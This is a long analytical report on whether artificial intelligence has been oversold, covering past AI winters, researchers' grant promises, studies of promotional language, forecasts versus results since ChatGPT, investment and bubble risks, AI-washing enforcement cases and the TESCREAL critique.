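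The most ambitious project was Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by typing in an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge. He estimated this would take 2,000 years of human labour, after which the machine could learn the rest by reading. According to Communications of the ACM, an industrial consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures are probably for the whole consortium, because 400 people would have finished the work in five years. Cyc now contains 30 million rules, but it has never acquired general knowledge by reading.

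At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, the driverless vehicles failed, the Japanese gave up, the start-ups went bankrupt and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He called this unlikely, but most of it happened. His warning shows that at least an expert who did not want to join in could see at the time that the field was promising too much.

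This second winter lasted about two decades in the United States and Britain. By 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak in the 1980s. But South Korean funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and researchers elsewhere continued some of the most important work under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Counting mentions of "AI" therefore exaggerates how far research declined.

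### What British researchers say about their own promises

Galanos took the unusual approach of asking AI specialists how they themselves make promises. The thesis draws on 25 interviews held in Britain between 2017 and 2019, before the release of ChatGPT. Most were with members of a robotics centre shared by two universities, and the chapter on promises uses 14 of the interviews. Galanos thought the most valuable answers came from people with at least twenty years in the field, who could compare one round of hype with another. The younger researchers agreed that some promises were necessary to win grants.

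#### Winters and changes of name

The interviewees disagreed about when the AI winters had happened. One man took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s, supposedly in the middle of the second winter, and noticed nothing wrong. Another experienced a severe winter in 2007 and 2008, when he was trying to sell an AI investment fund to rich families and fund managers. Ten years later, he said, almost anyone with AI in a business plan could get money. Both accounts could be right, since the first man was studying in a busy department and the second was selling an unfashionable product.

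Several described researchers renaming their work to suit funders, much as McDermott had predicted. Lighthill's report had left such a bad impression of AI that the Alvey programme avoided the term and funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems" instead. AI researchers hated the name, one recalled, "but we still took the money". Galanos thinks the new name also protected Alvey's reputation, because people could hardly accuse the programme of breaking AI's promises if it had never claimed to be doing AI.

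By 2017, the incentive to avoid the term "AI" had reversed. A construction engineer who edits a journal on automation said that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it wasn't AI. Machine learning is a branch of AI, so the applicant could satisfy them by calling the same research AI. Another interviewee recalled being able to choose the name of her master's degree when she finished it in 2000, and rejecting "artificial intelligence" because it sounded old-fashioned.

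Galanos concludes that the idea of recurring AI winters is misleading because AI is a bundle of technologies that keep developing when the label falls out of favour. This is persuasive about the research, but it does not mean that there were no winters. A laboratory may close and its staff lose their jobs even if the research continues under another name.

#### Exaggeration in proposals

A specialist in computer-generated characters put it most bluntly, saying that researchers "have to overpromise or they don't get funded". She described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. She and her colleagues told him not to promise speech recognition, which did not work on children's voices at the time. The reviewers in his university's internal competition wanted him to promise speech recognition anyway. They were social scientists who did not know what the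 robot could do and would not have to build it.

A senior researcher on computer vision for driverless vehicles said he had to be "bullish" about what his work might achieve, because British funding applications had to include a statement of their likely impact. Another researcher said rewarding promises "just produces better promises", and suggested that funders should instead reward institutions for what they had already done. That would help groups with a good record but make it harder for new ones to start.

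Other interviewees did not think exaggeration always helps. A professor who works on conversational AI said that reviewers for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main British funder in the field, object when applicants oversell themselves and want a definite problem and a believable method. She had more trouble with the European Research Council, which wanted something visionary, and had never won one of its grants.

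A veteran of the Alvey years defended some of the field's bold forecasts as "motivational statements", which the founders made to make listeners want to join them. He said that carefully qualified forecasts inspire nobody, and that the trouble starts when politicians treat motivational statements as predictions. This defence is generous, because the founders also gave such forecasts to their funders, and a minister can reasonably take a statement with a date in it as a prediction.

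In 2013 David Willetts, the science minister, published a pamphlet on "eight great technologies" that Britain should support, alongside £1.5 billion of extra capital spending on science, the largest sum in the thesis. An interviewee said that the list had seven items until a colleague sat next to Willetts on a train to London and persuaded him to add robotics and AI. The story is second-hand, and officials might have added robotics anyway. But if it is true, that conversation did more for British robotics than promotional language in proposals.

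#### Curiosity and fashion

Galanos distinguishes between researchers who explore and those who exploit. Explorers, associated in the thesis with a "romantic" type of researcher, want to understand intelligence, while exploiters tailor their interests to government strategy and to what funders currently like. One interviewee, who had moved from industry to academia, said cheerfully that he would go where the money was.

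Most of the others did some of both. A researcher in biologically inspired computing won grants for medical applications and pursued his more interesting ideas in his spare time or with doctoral students. A retired specialist had used defence money for open-ended research on driverless vehicles, though he despised the arms trade. An oceanographer said that enthusiasm for machine learning was paying for basic research on underwater robots that no company would have supported. So researchers can use funding for fashionable topics to pursue their own interests, provided they can find a connection between the two.

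One interviewee said his group took money for one project and then did another, because British funders made few checks after awarding a grant. He also described how a scientist could advise a research council to fund a topic, suggest the wording for its call for proposals, and then apply using the same words. Galanos promised the interviewees anonymity, which probably made them franker but also means that nobody can check such stories.

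Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the interviewees depended mostly on public grants. Some of their forecasts have also turned out to be wrong. The Alvey veteran had learned from past overpromising to expect disappointment, and he thought AI's progress would slow down as people noticed the faults of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and the delays to driverless cars. Instead, ChatGPT was released and investment grew far beyond its previous level.

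### Counting the adjectives

Larger studies have measured promotional language in grant applications, mostly in medicine. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) analysed 901,717 summaries of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded between 1985 and 2020. It identified 139 adjectives, such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented", that had become much more or less common and that a writer could usually delete or replace without losing information. Of these, 130 had become more common. The share of summaries containing at least one of these words rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020.

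The total frequency of these words roughly doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 in every million words. Later papers sometimes repeat the average increase per word, 1,378 per cent, as if it described the total, but that average gives words that were rare in 1985 as much weight as common ones. Some of the change also reflects fashion in English. "Important" and "major" became less common as "critical" and "key" took their place, and 36 per cent of the summaries in 2020 called something "novel", which by then may have meant little more than "new".

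Applicants may have picked up the habit from the NIH itself. A follow-up study, Millar, Batalo and Budgell's *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022), examined 16,495 NIH announcements inviting applications. The announcements used 138 of the 139 adjectives, and used them 41 per cent more often in 2020 than in 1992. The use of 55 of the words changed in a similar way in the announcements and the applications. The NIH also scores proposals for "significance" and "innovation", so applicants who call their projects significant and innovative may simply be addressing the scoring criteria.

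#### Do the words win the money?

Studies of successful applications cannot answer this, because the rejected ones might contain just as much promotional language. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied both successful and rejected applications. They had 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 that researchers at one American university had sent to the NIH or the National Science Foundation (NSF). They counted the same 139 promotional words, which made up about 1 per cent of a typical proposal.

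At the Danish foundation, applications with a share of promotional words one percentage point higher had 46 per cent higher odds of success, after adjustments for factors such as the applicant's age, publications and previous grants. A typical applicant would have to double the number of such words to reach that increase, which would correspond to a rise in the chance of funding from about 15 to 20 per cent. The American proposals showed a similar pattern.

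Even so, funded and rejected proposals used nearly the same amount of promotional language on average. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, studied more than 11,000 biomedical applications to the Danish foundation and the NIH. Promotional words made up 0.93 per cent of the funded NIH proposals and 0.89 per cent of the rejected ones, a difference of two words in a 5,000-word proposal. An applicant's record explained more of the outcome than the language did. The two papers share most of their authors and appear to share much of their data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

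Neither paper shows that the words caused the success. A scientist with an exciting preliminary result has a good reason to write "exciting", and reviewers may be responding to the result rather than the word. An experienced research group may also have better ideas and more help with its writing. The adjustments cover publications and past grants but cannot cover everything that makes one idea better than another.

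Peng and colleagues found some evidence that promotional language reflects the merit of the ideas. Proposals with more of it also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, the researchers' measure of originality, and when funded, they led to papers in more prominent journals. But originality, measured this way, did not make a proposal more likely to win funding, so it cannot explain why the promotional proposals did better, though some other kind of merit might.

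They also replaced the promotional words with neutral ones and used a computer model to rate how positive each version sounded. With all the words replaced, about nine in ten of the American proposals were rated less positive than before. This confirms that the words make proposals sound more positive, but no human reviewers took part, so it doesn't show whether the words affect reviewers' scores. A better test would send real reviewers otherwise identical proposals, half with the promotional words and half without, and compare the scores.

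Adjectives are also only a small part of overpromising. A proposal can promise the impossible in the neutral language that the psychologist's reviewers wanted. Researchers may also understate their ambitions. In *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, scientists described cutting the riskiest parts out of proposals because funders preferred projects that would probably work. Applicants therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much a project matters while choosing one that is unlikely to fail.

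#### Is AI worse than other fields?

*Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* (Wang and Sun, 2026) compared 400 grants from the United States and China with resulting papers. The researchers had a Google AI model score each text from 1 to 10 for grand claims about national needs or transforming society. Two people also scored a fifth of the grant-paper pairs, and their scores mostly matched the model's. In both countries, the AI grants made much grander claims than the cancer grants. The published papers in both fields used far more technical language than the grants, and the drop in grand claims was larger for AI.

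Wang and Sun suggest that scientists use the grand language to win funding and then carry on with sound research. That fits what Galanos heard, but their comparison of AI and cancer grants has weaknesses. The American AI grants came from the NSF and the cancer grants from the NIH, and the NSF requires applicants to explain how their work will benefit society. The study also used only the most-cited paper from each grant, so it offers little evidence about projects that disappointed.

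The published papers were calmer than the proposals, but scientific papers in general are becoming more promotional too. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) found that 133 of the 139 adjectives became more common in the abstracts of 2.4 million NIH-funded articles. Promotional abstracts are also linked to more citations, according to *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, which gives authors some reason to keep using such language after they win funding.

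### Has the money narrowed AI research?

If researchers change what they study to win funding, and not just how they describe it, a field may end up covering fewer topics. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) tested this by measuring the variety of topics in AI preprints. Variety grew while researchers were finding new uses for deep learning, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies covered a narrower range than universities, concentrating on language, vision, information retrieval and the hardware for large models, and doing less on health and on ethical and legal questions.

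These results describe the field before ChatGPT. Large language models may have narrowed the range of methods further while widening the range of problems that people use AI to study, so a new count could find more variety or less. Industry's influence has grown. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new American AI PhD graduates who took jobs in industry rose from about 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021.

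Public funding and academic fashion can narrow a field even without pressure from companies. One of Galanos's interviewees finished a doctorate in 1999, just as his AI department merged with computer science and cognitive science. He said that statistical machine learning took over and that colleagues frowned on approaches inspired by evolution, such as his own. He regretted the loss of variety, though he did not think the new direction was wrong, because it produced much of AI's later success.

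Narrowing doesn't always make a field worse. It makes sense for more people to use a method that works, and the concentration on deep learning has produced remarkable results. But researchers were once equally confident about the wrong method. The leading AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s taught systems based on symbols and logical rules. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt had achieved any success.

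Geoffrey Hinton was working on such networks then. According to a biographical account that Galanos quotes, he took a job at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s without asking about the salary, and later found that he earned about a third less than his colleagues. The textbooks were right that his approach had not yet worked. It needed far more data and computing power than anyone had at the time, and it survived partly because a few people kept working on it when there was little money in it.

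## Has the current AI boom been oversold?

The current boom began with ChatGPT in late 2022, so its promises can be compared with four years of events. AI systems have improved faster than most forecasters expected, and the companies selling them have taken in more money. But the largest technology companies are spending so much on data centres that nobody knows whether investors will get their money back, and AI has had little visible effect on economic growth or employment. Whether someone oversold AI therefore depends on what they promised. Outcomes are only a partial test of hype, because a forecast can go well beyond the evidence available at the time and still come true by luck.

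### What the systems can do

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this conclusion suits him, but he also faults his own forecasts.

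The table shows some of his comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years.

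| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
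| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study of the forecasting panel he had joined, reported that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance by 2040, even counting solutions where AI only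 gave substantial help. A few people expected a solution too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve such a problem during 2025. If OpenAI's solution holds up, he was nine months early, a much smaller error than the survey median's 28 years.

Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. These forecasters had expected more by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. Their only large miss was a hacking test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. They probably followed AI more closely than most people do. Todd says he erred because progress had sped up in 2024 and he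 didn't know whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Even *AI 2027*, which was more aggressive than most forecasts, predicted far too little revenue, although it overestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. They raised that figure to 75 per cent in July.

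AI company leaders have made several predictions that did not come true on time. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The following month Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, predicted that AI "employees" with their own memories and passwords would be working inside large companies within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) counts both predictions as failures and calls such executives "desperate PR men". The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades the most prominent public predictions, had graded five by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal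 score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A site that collects the most hyped predictions will include many bad ones, but some of its ratings are harsh. It rates Sam Altman's forecast about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 as a failure, though it was at least partly right. Todd sensibly suggests assuming that whatever company leaders promise in six months will take between six and 18. That fits Amodei's forecast fairly well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though not 90 per cent of all code.

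Anthropic has forecast that "powerful AI", which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the description leaves important details unclear, so people may still disagree after that date about whether the forecast came true.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam makes a better objection to the optimists' record. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. Naam looked at OpenAI's and Google's published results for AI on their own staff's work, and found that it handled much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart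 would predict.

Naam and Todd can both be right. AI beat most forecasts of its test scores, but companies that buy AI are paying for help with messy work. The scores did not justify promises that AI would soon do a whole job.

### What the companies sell

Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark because customers have to pay, but annualised revenue still needs careful reading. It is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than what the company has taken in. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September 2026, but its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*. That was still nearly 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

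Todd may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, more than twice the July figure for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was too low, even though a sceptic might have called it hype at the time.

AI companies have high sales and a growing number of customers, but sceptics question whether those customers will ever pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. A quarter of American businesses used AI in October 2026, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. The Week describes Anthropic as either barely profitable or $80 billion in the red, depending on the accounting measure, and puts its projected spending on computing and infrastructure at over $900 billion.

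### Whether investors will get their money back

Goldman Sachs puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 at $757 billion, up 84 per cent in a year, according to Barchart's *Wall Street’s AI Spending Warning Could Make Nvidia the Biggest Casualty*. Analysts expect about $920 billion in 2027. Microsoft and Amazon, the only two of the four that disclose their AI revenue, together earn $60–70 billion a year from it but are spending about $400 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*.

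That comparison is too harsh, because a data centre earns money for years after it is paid for. But estimates that allow for this are still high. The Business Times cites one that AI would need to bring in $2.5 trillion a year to cover current and planned spending, and The Week cites one of $3.5 trillion by 2032, equal to 9 per cent of America's economic output. These figures are 25 and 35 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were selling in July, though other companies would earn part of the money.

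The investment bank Panmure Liberum modelled the return on the spending between 2025 and 2030. The German site finanzen.net gives the results in *KI-Blase vor dem Platzen?*: a loss of 9 per cent for Microsoft, 15 per cent for Google, 28 per cent for Meta and 35 per cent for the software company Oracle, with a small gain for Amazon. The model is reasonable as a warning but poor as a forecast. The bank assumed that AI systems cost nothing to run, which makes the returns look better than they are. It also charged all the spending against new AI sales, which makes the losses look worse, because some of the spending replaces old servers or protects existing businesses such as search.

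Borrowing has made the boom riskier. The four companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. In 2026 they have borrowed about $214 billion, up from $83 billion in 2025, by The Week's count. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent all the cash from its operations on capital projects in the second quarter. Meta has also kept some of its financing obligations off its balance sheet, which makes them harder for investors to see.

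Suppliers and customers also finance one another. In November 2025, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Such sales are real, because Anthropic uses the computing to serve paying customers. But some of the suppliers' revenue may have started as their own investment. If the customer runs into trouble, the supplier loses both sales and the value of its investment. Makers of telephone equipment suffered similar losses around 2001, after lending start-ups the money to buy their products.

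Stock prices are ambiguous evidence. AI-linked companies have gained around $27 trillion in value since ChatGPT appeared and make up about 30 per cent of the American stock market, which looks like a bubble. Yet by late November 2026, after weeks of falling prices, Nvidia's shares cost only 9.8 times the profits analysts expected over the next year, down from 25 times in January, according to Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage*. By comparison, shares in Cisco, which made internet equipment, cost more than 100 times its profits in 2000.

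The sceptics answer that expected profits are only forecasts, which depend on the spending boom continuing. Investors' and analysts' views have diverged, for example, on Advanced Micro Devices, a rival of Nvidia. Between the end of September and late November, analysts raised their forecast of its profits by 23 per cent while its share price fell by 31 per cent. Anthropic's valuation depends even more on future growth. Its stock-market launch valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 23 times its annualised revenue in September.

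Optimists reply that AI companies have real customers, unlike many internet start-ups of the 1990s. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says that even with this year's spending, the company will not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Todd's revenue figures support his claim. Sales have grown faster than superforecasters expected, so it is hard to deny that people want the product.

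### How a useful technology can ruin its investors

AI could succeed as a technology and still be a financial bubble. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors, but the trains kept running. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks. By 2001 only a small percentage of the optical fibre they had laid in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of others went bankrupt. The fibre now carries internet traffic, so the engineers were right about the technology and the eventual demand.

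The investors lost because customers arrived too late. Several companies built networks at once, each hoping to get ahead of the others. They built far more than customers needed and had to compete by cutting prices. The low prices were good for the public but left the companies unable to repay their debts. After the bankruptcies, new owners could buy the networks cheaply and make a profit at the same low prices.

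Unlike the unused fibre, AI data centres are busy, and so far demand has grown faster than expected. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that he might have chips he could not plug in because powered buildings, not customers, were in short supply. But unused fibre can still work after ten years in the ground. Microsoft now expects its data-centre buildings to last 25 years, but the chips inside will be out of date within several. If demand comes five years late, somebody will have to buy new chips.

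Investors could also lose money even with plenty of demand for AI. Mint notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums to stay ahead of cheaper models. If the cheaper models become good enough for most work, customers will switch and keep the savings. Shareholders could then get very little even if society gets everything the companies promised.

### What society has gained so far

Companies that use AI have had mixed results. A widely quoted study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in July 2025 that 95 per cent of organisations saw no measurable return after six months. In a survey by the accountancy firm PwC, only 12 per cent of chief executives said AI had both cut costs and raised revenue, and the consultancy Bain found that savings often fell well short of expectations. These results are not damning, because six months is a short trial, today's agents are much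 better than the tools of early 2025, and PwC's 12 per cent excludes companies that only cut their costs. But companies that sell AI as a way to save money immediately have clearly promised too much to many of their customers.

National statistics show little change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and says this makes it more puzzling that the expected growth and job losses have not appeared.

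If AI helps with 5.7 per cent of work tasks and saves a quarter of the time on each, it saves about 1.4 per cent of all working time. Spread over several years, a gain of that size would be hard to see in the statistics. Todd and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on growth or jobs by now, so they were right on this point, unlike the bolder company leaders.

Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the industry was about right on technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That could still come true, but he too has softened his tone. The economist David Autor suggests that the executives may have changed their tone because they noticed that the labour market was not collapsing, or because they realised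 that it is bad business to tell people your product will destroy the economy.

Layoff announcements are poor evidence of whether AI has been oversold. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey cut the workforce of his payments company, Block, by half and told shareholders that AI tools let it do more with far fewer people. He may be right, but a chief executive who has hired too many people would rather credit AI than admit the mistake.

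### Money for a name

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that switched to ".com" names during the 1990s internet boom. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares earned about 74 per cent more than one would normally expect. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, which is strong evidence that investors were reacting to the name.

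The three economists found no sign that the gain faded and called it permanent, but they were writing about a rising market. A follow-up study covered the period after the crash of 2000, when companies hurried to drop ".com" from their names. Those that did gained about 64 per cent over sixty days, according to a summary by Rau, who worked on both studies. Rau and colleagues also found that mutual funds attracted about 30 per cent more money in the year after they took a fashionable name, although their performance did not improve.

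The shoe company Allbirds is a recent parallel. In April 2026 it sold its shoe business for $39 million and said it would rent out AI chips under the name NewBird AI. Its shares rose 435 per cent in a day, to $13.33, according to FashionUnited's *Allbirds rebrands as NewBird AI, stock jumps 400 percent*. In June it changed its name again, to Smartbird, and appointed a chief executive from an AI company. The shares rose by more than 40 per cent, but only to $5.68, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allbirds stock takes flight after announcing new CEO and name change* (2026). Anyone who had bought at $13.33 in April had lost more than half their money. Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, noted that the company still had no customers or data centres. Unlike many of the ".com" companies, however, it planned to change its business as well as its name.

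Other companies have lied about using AI, which American regulators call "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after claiming that its AI learned from clients' data to pick winning companies. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

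One accusation of overselling concerns Nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. The app was supposed to let customers buy from any online shop with one tap while AI completed the purchase. Federal prosecutors in New York allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted.

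The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026 but brought three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). Two concerned trading schemes that supposedly used AI. One advertised trading signals with 98 per cent accuracy, and the other rented out trading bots that, the SEC says, did not exist. Hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). The third case was against GenesisAI, a start-up that the SEC says falsely claimed to have a waiting list of customers for its marketplace of AI models.

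GenesisAI and its founder raised more than $5.3 million and agreed to pay just over $100,000 to settle with the SEC (Perera, 2026, *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering*). That is about 2 per cent of what they raised, which is unlikely to deter many imitators. Companies have more to fear from the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and from investors. The Commission started more than a dozen cases about exaggerated or invented AI in 2025, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) reports that investors' class actions over AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Some of these are against companies with real AI products, and in those cases a court has to decide how much exaggeration the law allows.

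## Do transhumanist beliefs drive the race to build AGI?

The hope of profit gives AI companies an obvious reason to spend heavily. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that a set of ideologies descended from eugenics also drives the race to build AGI. People with such beliefs helped found the leading laboratories, and the race might have started years later without them. But companies with no roots in these ideologies now spend as much or more, which is hard to explain if belief is the main cause.

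### What Gebru and Torres argue

Torres, a former longtermist who turned against the movement, explained the origin of the acronym TESCREAL in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a public conversation with Gebru. They wanted to write about eugenics and AGI but could hardly mention anyone without listing several affiliations. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. So they combined the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

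Cosmism, the least familiar of the seven, is the hope that people will merge with machines, leave Earth and eventually redesign the universe. The name comes from a group of nineteenth-century Russian thinkers, but Gebru and Torres mean the version in Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which looks forward to "spacetime engineering", according to Globaia's guide to their paper. Goertzel matters to their argument because he co-edited the first book on AGI, in 2007. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the book took its title from Shane Legg's phrase. Gebru did not know what cosmism was until she read the book, and was surprised to find that Goertzel wanted a "transhuman AGI" that would go beyond humanity.

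Gebru and Torres start by tracing the seven ideologies to eugenics, a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In what they call the first wave, Francis Galton and his followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. In the second wave, people would use genetic engineering and other technologies to choose improvements for themselves or their children, and see results within a generation. Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as an example of this second wave. Julian Huxley links the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

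They also argue that the old attitudes survived. In 1996, members of the extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested for judging people's potential. The score subtracted points for a normal IQ of 100 and added points only for an IQ above 120.

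Gebru and Torres also claim that hopes of paradise and fears of extinction are part of the same project. Believers expect a well-designed AGI to solve all of humanity's problems and a badly designed one to kill everybody. On either view, AGI is the most important thing in the world, and people who think they understand it have a reason to build it first. Torres says that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine the same future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that future arrives. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres compares their quarrels to family disputes and calls TESCREAL a "secular religion" that has shaped all the major AI companies.

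Gebru and Torres name eight present or former billionaires who hold these ideologies or share their vision of the future: Musk, Altman, the investors Thiel and Andreessen, and the donors Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Buterin. According to Gebru and Torres, the eight have together put tens of billions of dollars into this bundle of ideologies, and the money motivated much of the research on AGI.

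Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that pursuing AGI does harm whether or not anyone builds it. Companies use enormous amounts of energy and data, avoid blame by describing their products as if they were people, and call themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe systems. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. An engineer can test a program that reads chest X-rays against X-rays whose diagnosis is known, but nobody can test a chatbot on everything people will ask it to do, because nobody can list all those requests.

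This proposal does not depend on the history of eugenics, and it identifies a real problem. But general systems are popular because one model can do thousands of small jobs that nobody would have paid to build a separate program for. A hospital can also test a general model on X-rays before using it to read them. A laboratory can pursue AGI and still build narrow tools. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the kind of system that Gebru and Torres recommend.

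They concede that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views, and that many people working on AI may not realise how close they are to them. This makes their claim harder to prove, because if most engineers have never heard of cosmism, the ideologies can drive the race only through the few people who set the goals and raise the money. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, puts the thesis a little more cautiously in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which describes the ideas as motivating "much of" the goal of AGI.

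### Critics and defenders of the label

The best-known reply comes from Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will have blood on their hands. Gebru and Torres put both men in the same bundle. (Andreessen adopted the label himself for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which found the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. He was probably teasing his critics.)

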